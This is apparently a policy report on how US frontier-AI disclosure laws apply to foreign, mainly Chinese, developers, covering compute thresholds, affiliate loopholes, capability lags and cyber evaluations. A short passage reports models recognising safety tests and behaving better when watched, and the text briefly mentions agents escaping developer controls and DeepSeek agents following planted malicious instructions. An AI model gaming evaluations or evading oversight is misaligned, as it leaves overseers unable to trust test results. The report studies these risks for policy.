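| GLM-5, by Z.ai (February 2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 15 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | more than 32 trillion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 11 times |

A model with 49 billion active parameters would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach the 10^26 threshold, more than ten times the number DeepSeek reported. If Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was trained on 50 trillion tokens, it would have crossed the threshold in pretraining only if it had more than 333 billion active parameters. DeepSeek's training compute nearly tripled in sixteen months. At that rate, the company would cross the threshold in about 2029, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

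The legal count also includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training program reinforces its successful attempts. Generating a practice token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. DeepSeek would have had to train V4-Pro on about 230 trillion practice tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning that used as much compute as pretraining would only have doubled the total, to about 1.9 × 10^25. Leaving out this later training therefore probably does not change whether any model in the table reaches 10^26, but it could for a successor whose pretraining ended at 6 × 10^25.

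Deciding what should count is harder when one model helps to train another. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3 without including the training of its teacher, R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at about $294,000, excluding the base model it started from, so this omission may have been small. But a developer trying to stay below a legal threshold could move much more of its work into training a teacher or generating data. The US definitions do not specify whether that work counts, or whether abandoned training runs do. The paper recommends counting all of it, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has recommended leaving out discarded branches.

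In January, Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) described a version of the state's act that also covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation had cost more than $5 million in computing. That clause would have mattered for Chinese developers, whom US officials accuse of distilling American models on a large scale. According to MultiState, the final act instead follows California's definition of covered models, which has no such clause.

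The threshold may also become less useful as training methods improve. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* notes that developers may learn to train more capable and riskier models with fewer than 10^26 operations (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025). California's Department of Technology must therefore report each year from 2027 on whether to update the thresholds. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Department's Under Secretary may only "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. If a foreign laboratory trained a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

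### Revenue and spending

Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, earns more than $100 billion a year, far above the $500 million at which the states' heavier duties begin. But those duties apply only to frontier developers, and revenue alone does not make a company one. Based on Alibaba's published figures, pretraining its 2025 model Qwen3-235B took only about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, too few for that model to qualify Alibaba as a frontier developer.

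Z.ai, by contrast, had revenue of about $43 million in 2024 and spent about $300 million on research and development, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026. Even if GLM-5 had crossed the compute threshold, a company of that size would have had only the lighter state duties. Under the FRONTIER Act, revenue and spending are counted over 36 months. At its 2024 pace, Z.ai would have about $130 million in revenue over that period, above the bill's $50 million test, and $900 million in spending, just below its $1 billion test. Its spending was rising fast, so it has probably passed both figures by now, unless a court read the bill's phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" to exclude money spent inside China.

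An American regulator might have to estimate these amounts for a private laboratory such as DeepSeek. It would also have to consider affiliates under common control, which could include High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew.

New York's earlier wording would have dealt better with young companies. It classed developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The March 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Casper and colleagues recommend separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger a duty. By contrast, the US instruments generally apply the heavier duties only to developers that meet both the compute test and the financial test. A cost threshold could still miss some models, since the one in the rival AI Kill Switch Act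 is about 17 times what DeepSeek reported for V3.

### Foreign companies selling access to Americans

Chinese developers already sell to American customers through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China listed "API-accessible systems" from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax among its concerns in *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*.

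If one of these models crosses the compute threshold, all three instruments formally require its developer to publish a release report. Enforcement then depends on the developer's American assets. Alibaba has shares listed in New York and cloud data centres in the United States, so it has much more to lose by ignoring a judgment than a laboratory with no assets there. Even so, a court would not automatically let the government collect a penalty imposed on one Alibaba company from another.

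A developer with no American assets could also stop selling to Americans. That would remove its clearest connection to US law, but Americans might still be able to use the model if the developer had published the weights.

### Foreign open-weight models on American servers

Once a developer publishes its weights, any company with enough servers can offer the model to customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service and told Reuters that it runs its Chinese models only through approved US-based providers, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The American cloud company has the assets, staff and offices that make a law enforceable, but the law does not make it responsible for the report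 because it did not train the model.

The U.S. House of Representatives text explicitly requires "the frontier developer of such model" to publish the report. California's wording is less clear. It places the duty on a frontier developer that deploys a new frontier model, without clearly saying that the company must have developed that model itself. A cloud company that trains its own frontier models and also hosts a foreign one could fall under that wording for the foreign model. A court would probably reject that reading, since the report describes intended uses and risk assessments that only the original developer can supply.

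The foreign developer deploys the model when it makes the weights available to Americans. If the model is above the threshold, the framework covers it and the gap is in enforcement. Today's models with published figures fall below the threshold, so the gap is in the definition. Incident reports would add little in either case, because a developer that gives away its weights, whether foreign or American, has no record of what people do with their copies and may never learn of an incident.

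The federal government's voluntary review does not fill this gap. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people briefed on White House meetings, who said that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it expressly places no restriction on open models after release. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) also report that the framework leaves out open-weight models.

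These accounts agree, but they all rely on unnamed people, some of whom may have attended the same meeting on 4 August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House finalised the framework that month without publishing it, so outsiders cannot check the wording. The exclusion may also be temporary. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

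The framework excludes American open-weight models too, but the exclusion matters more for Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models overlap heavily (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Extending the framework to open-weight models would achieve little with Chinese developers by itself, because the framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government. A source in the same article said that "China doesn't care about that."

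### American products built on foreign base models

A company can download a foreign base model and train it further. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its flagship model this way from a Moonshot base model, according to a House committee investigation covered in Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

Suppose an American company starts with Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.9 × 10^24 operations to train, and uses three times as much computing for its own training. The total is about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the threshold, so the finished product is not a frontier model however the law divides the computing between the two developers.

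Suppose a foreign developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a larger base model and published the weights, and an American company added 3 × 10^24. The finished model would exceed the threshold. But California's code, as published by Counsel Stack, defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the threshold. The American company used only 3% of the threshold amount itself, so it is probably not a frontier developer.

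The FRONTIER Act omits the words about what the person has used. It covers an entity that "has trained" a frontier model using the required amount of computing, and it counts the original training run together with any later modification. The government could argue that the American company trained the finished model, so the combined total counts as the company's. The company could answer that its own training was only the last 3 × 10^24 operations, which seems the more natural reading.

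There are good reasons not to count the base model. Casper and colleagues would generally exclude resources that a developer obtains openly and for free, because everyone else already has access to them and reliable figures for their training are often missing. If they counted, an American start-up's legal duties could depend on a number that only a company in Beijing knows.

Yet a small amount of extra training can change what a model does, including by removing its refusals. California's earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model. The company in the example would have fallen well below that threshold too.

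Federal officials have considered a different disclosure for such products. The proposal would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by the Hindustan Times. This would help the government find out where the models are used, which the House investigators said was difficult to track, but it would not produce information about what the models can do.

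### Foreign laboratories that use a model only internally

A foreign laboratory might train a model above the threshold and let only its own researchers use it. The model would probably fall outside all three instruments if it had no connection to New York, California or US commerce.

Internal models are the most likely to go unnoticed by outsiders. A product has a release date and customers, and researchers can examine published weights, but the only public signs of an internal model may be indirect, such as chip purchases.

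A developer can keep a powerful model out of general circulation for some time. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding flaws in software, and it strictly limited the model's release, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic chose to announce Mythos, but a foreign laboratory with a similar model could use it to find flaws or speed up its own research without telling anyone, and no regulator would know which company to ask for a report.

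### American companies that train through foreign affiliates

An American company could move its training to a foreign subsidiary to avoid disclosure. Training abroad is common in the industry. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet but has its headquarters in London.

This would rarely work if the company also sold the model to Americans. The definitions cover anyone who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training, which fits a parent that orders and pays for a training run. The parent has American assets, and a court can usually order it to produce records it has a right to obtain from its subsidiary. The states also count affiliates' revenue, so a subsidiary with no sales of its own does not avoid the heavier duties.

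Read literally, the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate leaves out the simplest arrangement, in which a parent owns its subsidiary directly. The Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that another entity controls in the same way, while California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. Under the literal reading, a foreign subsidiary could spend $2 billion on training, report no revenue and fall below the $50 million revenue threshold. A court would probably reject this reading because it defeats the purpose of counting affiliates, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding the word "directly".

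Dividing the training between companies is a more promising way to avoid the law. Suppose one subsidiary pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The training takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither subsidiary reaches the threshold alone. California combines affiliates' revenue but has no equivalent rule for their computing. The state could reply that the parent company initiated both stages and intended to use the full amount of computing. That argument would be strong if internal plans showed a single project.

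Casper and colleagues suggest treating companies in a formal partnership as one developer. They also anticipate that a developer might publish a partly trained model, then continue training it as though it were a free public resource. Regulators could still count the model if the same developer had released it within, for example, the previous six months.

Moving abroad only to avoid the current state laws would make little financial sense, because the fines are far smaller than the cost of setting up a large training operation in another country. The federal bill's daily penalties and required outside assessments would give companies a stronger reason to move.

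An internal model is harder to bring under New York's act. If the subsidiary trained and used it entirely in London, the parent's office in Manhattan would not by itself mean that the model was developed, deployed or operating in New York. California would have a better claim to regulate it if managers in San Francisco had planned and started the project.

### Foreign government and military laboratories

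New York appears to exclude government laboratories, and California and the federal bill probably do too. California refers only to a "person", which American courts usually presume does not include a sovereign government. The federal bill refers to an "entity", but a military laboratory working for its own armed forces does not obviously operate in commerce.

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 is another obstacle, because it generally protects foreign states, including companies they majority-own, from suits in American courts. An exception for commercial activity could allow a suit against a state-owned company that sold model access to Americans, but it would not normally allow a suit over a military laboratory's classified work.

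The line between public and private laboratories can be hard to draw. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of the Abu Dhabi government's research council, published the open-weight Falcon 180B model in 2023. Training its 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, far below the threshold. A larger model from the institute could raise a dispute over whether a government body was acting as an ordinary AI developer. A private company training a model under a military contract would not have a government's immunity, but if it never offered the model to outsiders, it would be in much the same position as any foreign laboratory with an internal model.

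### The six cases under each instrument

The table assumes that every model exceeds 10^26 operations and that the foreign developers are Chinese and have no American assets. It also treats New York's act and the FRONTIER Act as if they were already in force. For a smaller model, every entry for the three statutes would be "not covered". Under the voluntary federal framework, "covered on paper" means a developer may submit its model but does not have to. Illinois's law would probably produce results similar to California's.

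| Case | SB 53 | RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Voluntary federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company selling access to US users | Covered on paper | Covered on paper | Covered on paper | Not covered |
| Foreign open-weight model hosted by a US cloud company | Developer covered on paper; host not covered | Developer covered on paper; host not covered | Developer covered on paper; host not covered | Not covered |
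| US company fine-tuning a foreign base model, with little computing of its own | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, on the likelier reading | Covered on paper if the finished model is closed |
| Foreign laboratory using its model only internally | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, on the likelier reading | Not covered |
| US company training through a foreign affiliate | Covered and enforceable if the parent initiated the training | Covered and enforceable if the model has a link to New York; otherwise not covered | Covered and enforceable | Covered on paper if the model is closed |
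| Foreign government or military laboratory | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

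## Whether the missing information matters

A missing report matters only if having it would help a government prevent harm. The case for seeking reports from foreign developers rests on four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities exist, or soon will, in models made outside the United States.
2. The harm these models can do crosses borders.
3. Governments cannot learn enough about the models without reports from their developers.
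4. Better information would change what governments do.

The case fails if any one of these claims is false. For example, if American officials could learn everything they needed by testing a Chinese model themselves, its developer's report would add nothing, however dangerous the model was.

### How far foreign models trail American ones

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and most of the best closed ones are American, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of China's lag. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured this gap in May 2026 with an index that combines results from many benchmarks. It found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025,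 and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's researchers took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they resampled the benchmark results repeatedly, recalculating the index each time. They counted the open model as having caught up with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, since the older model could still score higher in the other 95%. When they instead required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose to six months.

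Even six months may be too short. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that the index leaves out models that American companies have not released. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's main estimate of four months, the gap would be nearly eight months. But some of the private tests ran the open models through outside hosting companies, whose service may have lowered the scores.

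*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looks only at cyberattack skills. It compares models on 70 separate tasks, from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need a security expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February.

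AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such simulations and none include active defenders. It also did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

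CAISI, the US government's testing body, reached similar conclusions about the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI had found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber skills.

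| Who measured | What | Chinese or open model | Comparable closed US model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best open-weight model, January–May 2026 | Varied by day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, reported by The Decoder | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
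| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber, separate tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Cyber, simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | Closed leaders of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Analysts disagree about which way the gap is moving. AISI had measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. CAISI saw a widening gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, while The Decoder points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. In a November 2026 joint report with the Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) rejected the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Its main example is an American developer's finding that Z.ai's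 newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was five months older. That five-month lag is within the range AISI had already measured. A week later, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

A lag of four to eight months therefore seems the safest estimate, which is short enough to support the first premise for cyberattacks. These models are also far below the legal compute threshold. In Epoch's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the training compute, although Epoch calls its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

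The evidence on biology is thinner. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%, according to a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. These figures come from a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026). UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that the leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. With a lag of four to eight months, the best Chinese models would have reached that level during 2026. But answering questions about a laboratory procedure is much easier than carrying it out, and neither result shows that a novice with one of these models could make a weapon.

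### Whether American reports already give the warning

If American developers reach every dangerous capability first and have to report it, the world can already learn from their reports that foreign models will follow within months. This is the strongest objection to the claim that foreign reports are needed, and the measurements largely support it. No foreign model led in any of the comparisons in the table.

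The way Chinese companies build their models strengthens the objection. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models to train their own (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026)). They allege that by mid-2026 Z.ai had used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in this way to improve its models' step-by-step reasoning (Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026)). If they are right, a report on GPT-5.5 also gives some indication of what Z.ai's next model may learn.

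However, the preview is uneven. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how misleading it would be to assume that a foreign model matches an American one across the board:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
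| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Building exploits for browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 on science questions. Anyone who expected it to match Opus 4.8 at building exploits too would have overestimated its score by almost 80%.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, did better than GLM-5.2 on the same cyber tests but failed at the most dangerous step of building an exploit, gaining the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable models did this on 20 of 41 browser flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. So a developer that copies an American model's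 outputs may not acquire all of its skills, and officials can't learn from an American report which ones are missing.

It tells them even less about safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks CAISI gave it. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks. American companies can monitor their customers and ban the dangerous ones, but anyone who downloads open weights can remove the refusals and use the model unobserved. A report that an American model is dangerous but well guarded could therefore falsely reassure them about a foreign model with the same capabilities.

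An American report also doesn't show when the foreign model will arrive, except to within several months. The summaries of internal use that American companies must file are confidential, so a regulator in Seoul couldn't read them and would get no warning.

### Harm in other countries

In late September and early October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. Citing public reports, the House Homeland Security Committee states that the attacker used a Chinese-made, open-source tool for probing networks, powered by a DeepSeek model. If that account is right, a Chinese developer's published weights contributed to serious harm in a country where the developer needed no office or customers. Biological harm could also cross borders, because a pathogen can spread far from where it is released.

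A sceptic can accept all this and still doubt that the foreign model made much difference. The attacker used a DeepSeek model, but the attack might have succeeded without it, since criminals can also misuse American models or work with older tools. Only harm beyond what those alternatives would have allowed counts in favour of a report on the foreign model.

DeepSeek's lower price is one likely source of additional harm. AISI estimated that one attempt to attack its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $850 could make ten attempts with the American model or about 700 with the Chinese one. DeepSeek's model made less progress per attempt, but it has no provider who might notice the attack and close the account.

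Foreign models can help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against the breach by an agent built on OpenAI's models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. A critic quoted in the same article, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. Their disagreement matters much more for a ban on open weights, which would take the models away from both attackers and defenders, than for a reporting duty, which would leave the models available and give defenders more information about them.

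### What governments can find out for themselves

Officials can learn a lot about an open-weight model without its developer's help. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 opinion article in Just Security by a former State Department official.

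CAISI's first major evaluation, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. The DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. According to the Just Security article, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

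The 2026 evaluations also corrected developers' claims. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5, except in mathematics, where it nearly matched the leading models. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that it could not have seen in training. In both cases, officials would have been worse informed if they had relied on the developer's report instead of running their own tests.

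The Decoder notes that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and an American agency does have reasons to rate Chinese products poorly. But CAISI's result on GLM-5.2's cyber skills closely matches AISI's, and neither reflects well on American policy, since a four-month lag is uncomfortably short.

These tests can also be quick. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to the former official. A report from DeepSeek would not have prevented that delay.

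### What tests of released models leave out

CAISI cannot test a model that a foreign laboratory keeps to itself. Even with the weights, testers could not discover things that only the developer or someone spying on it knows, such as whether thieves copied an earlier version, whether an agent escaped the developer's controls last month, or whether the company considered a release and cancelled it.

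Closed foreign models present a similar problem even after release. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public cannot obtain, with some safeguards switched off. It would need the Chinese developer's cooperation to test a closed Chinese model in the same way. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a selection of tests, and they had to estimate the model's overall cyber capability from a single benchmark.

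A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost never recognising a test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so outsiders could overestimate its safety. The developer has more ways to investigate because it has earlier versions of the model and records of how people use its service, although it might not use them.

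The remaining weakness is that when a developer publishes weights on the day it announces a model, the first government test comes too late to affect the release. AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible, because nobody can recall the copies.

Intelligence agencies may fill some of these gaps. The House committees received classified briefings, but outsiders can't judge how much those covered. On the public evidence, the third premise is weak for open-weight models that are already available and strong for unreleased models, internal use and incidents.

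### What foreign developers disclose voluntarily

Chinese developers often publish their models' parameter and token counts but have published much less about the models' dangers. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards.

Two indexes allow a wider comparison, although their December 2025 editions predate the 2026 models discussed here. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators covering areas such as training data, compute, risks and use. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below the average of about 40, but above the American company xAI, which scored 14. The AI Safety Index, from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, grades companies' safety practices as well as their openness. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, DeepSeek and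 Z.ai a D, and Alibaba a D−. The American companies Meta and xAI also received a D, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how open or careful it is.

Z.ai disclosed much more about its next model. On 14 August 2026, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The newsletter item *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and had vetted security partners evaluate it during the delay. These steps resemble what American law requires, although no American law obliged Z.ai to take them. They also make the Just Security article's claim that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor document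 them look too sweeping.

But voluntary reports tend to show the company at its best. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026)). Epoch's broader cyber index, however, put it half a year behind the leaders. Both results could be correct, because a model can lead on one test and trail on most others. A company that chooses its own tests can also stop publishing when a result is embarrassing, and Z.ai had published no cyber results two months earlier.

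### Decisions that a report could change

Governments have to decide when to warn hospitals, banks and power companies about a new kind of attack. Suppose an American developer reports in April that its model can take over a typical hospital network. If foreign models are four to eight months behind, an open-weight model with the same skill will appear between August and December. Hospitals that need six months to replace vulnerable equipment should start in April, and would finish in October. A foreign report would hardly affect the decision to warn them in April, because the American report is already enough to justify it.

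The foreign report would help hospitals time measures they cannot sustain for long, such as disconnecting equipment from the internet or having security staff on duty all night. No hospital could keep these measures up from August to December. If the foreign developer gave two weeks' notice, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, hospitals could take them when they mattered most.

Notice of this kind is valuable when it changes what officials decide. Suppose the emergency measures cost $20 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million if an attack came. They are worth taking if the probability of an attack is above 10%, so officials who put it at 5% would not act. A report that raised their estimate to 30% would lead them to act, with an expected net benefit of 0.3 × $200 million − $20 million = $40 million. If the report raised their estimate only to 8%, they would still not act.

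Reports could also help officials decide which software flaws to fix first, whether a government contractor may use a particular model, or whether to ask companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders more strictly. The think-tank report that Huxiu translated recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. AISI and CAISI needed a week for Kimi K3, so that deadline would be easier to meet if developers handed over their own results in advance. Financial regulators were already seeking more information about frontier AI in June 2026, when AISI official Andrew Strait warned that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

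The DeepSeek-R1 episode is the best evidence against the fourth premise. The government had test results within a week and, by the former official's account, did not publish them for months because the department's leaders could not decide what to do. More reports would not help an agency that behaves this way. A reporting scheme is likely to change decisions only if an official must read the reports and respond by a deadline.

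### The burden on American companies

Even useful reports may cost too much. Critics argue that if the United States can enforce a reporting duty only against companies with people or assets there, those companies will spend money and time on compliance while their foreign rivals spend theirs on better products. The House committees found that the United States already lacks an open-weight model that can compete with Chinese ones at the price and performance customers want, so further costs could be especially unwelcome to US developers of open-weight models.

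The computing cost of testing is small. AISI estimates $85 a run, so ten attempts at its simulated network with a leading American model cost $850. Expert staff cost far more. The Just Security article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust CAISI, including regular evaluations of Chinese models. The law surely requires a company to spend far less than that on its own reports. Spending the full $60 million would take 0.3% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion and 12% for one with $500 million. The leading American companies already publish system cards, so the law adds only part of the cost of reporting.

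The duty places little burden on American open-weight models either. Epoch estimates that OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss-120b with 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about one-twentieth of the legal threshold. An American developer could train a competitor to the Chinese models with several times as many operations and still not have to report it.

Delays caused by reporting could be a greater burden than the paperwork. If preparing a report delayed an American release by a month, that would use up an eighth to a quarter of a lead of four to eight months. The state laws impose no waiting period. A 45-day emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would use up more than a third of a four-month lead, but the government could issue one only if a catastrophic risk were imminent.

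Companies also worry that a detailed report could show rivals what to copy. The laws let companies redact trade secrets. A rival also probably learns far more from millions of answers extracted from the model than from a published summary of its test scores.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a related argument that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. Evaluations had shown Chinese models behind throughout the previous year, yet commentators kept describing China as catching up or about to win. Without an agreed figure, Qian warns, "get ahead first" can become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development. It could become one against disclosure too, although disclosure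 requires a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

The objection is therefore weak against the present state laws and stronger against a federal regime that had outside assessors and could stop a release. It is also an objection to a one-sided duty, and Congress could address the imbalance by relieving American companies or by finding a way to make foreign developers report too.

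## What the United States can do alone to obtain the information

A developer that can ignore an American court may still want American customers, chips or contracts. A *jurisdictional hook* is a fact that connects a developer to a country's law. The United States could use four such hooks without any other country's agreement: sales to Americans, the supply of advanced chips and rented computing, the American companies that host foreign models, and government purchasing. In each case, the government would withhold access until it received a report, so it would not have to collect a fine abroad.

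These conditions would need a different trigger from the 10^26 threshold, since Chinese models with published training compute figures fall well below it. Congress could set a lower compute threshold or base the duty on test results, such as a CAISI finding that a model is within six months of the leading models in cyberattack skills.

### A condition on selling to Americans

Congress has constitutional power over foreign commerce, so it could bar foreign developers from selling access to their models in the United States unless they filed a release report and appointed a local representative. Foreign carmakers must already appoint a US agent to receive legal papers, and the European Union requires many foreign AI developers to appoint a representative.

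If a foreign developer's US agent only received legal papers, it would be easier to sue the developer but not to collect a penalty. Congress could instead make the agent liable for a missing or false report. Few people would accept that role unless they could see the developer's evidence and hold a deposit against fines. If the law required a $5 million bond from an American bank, the government could collect up to that amount without going to a Chinese court.

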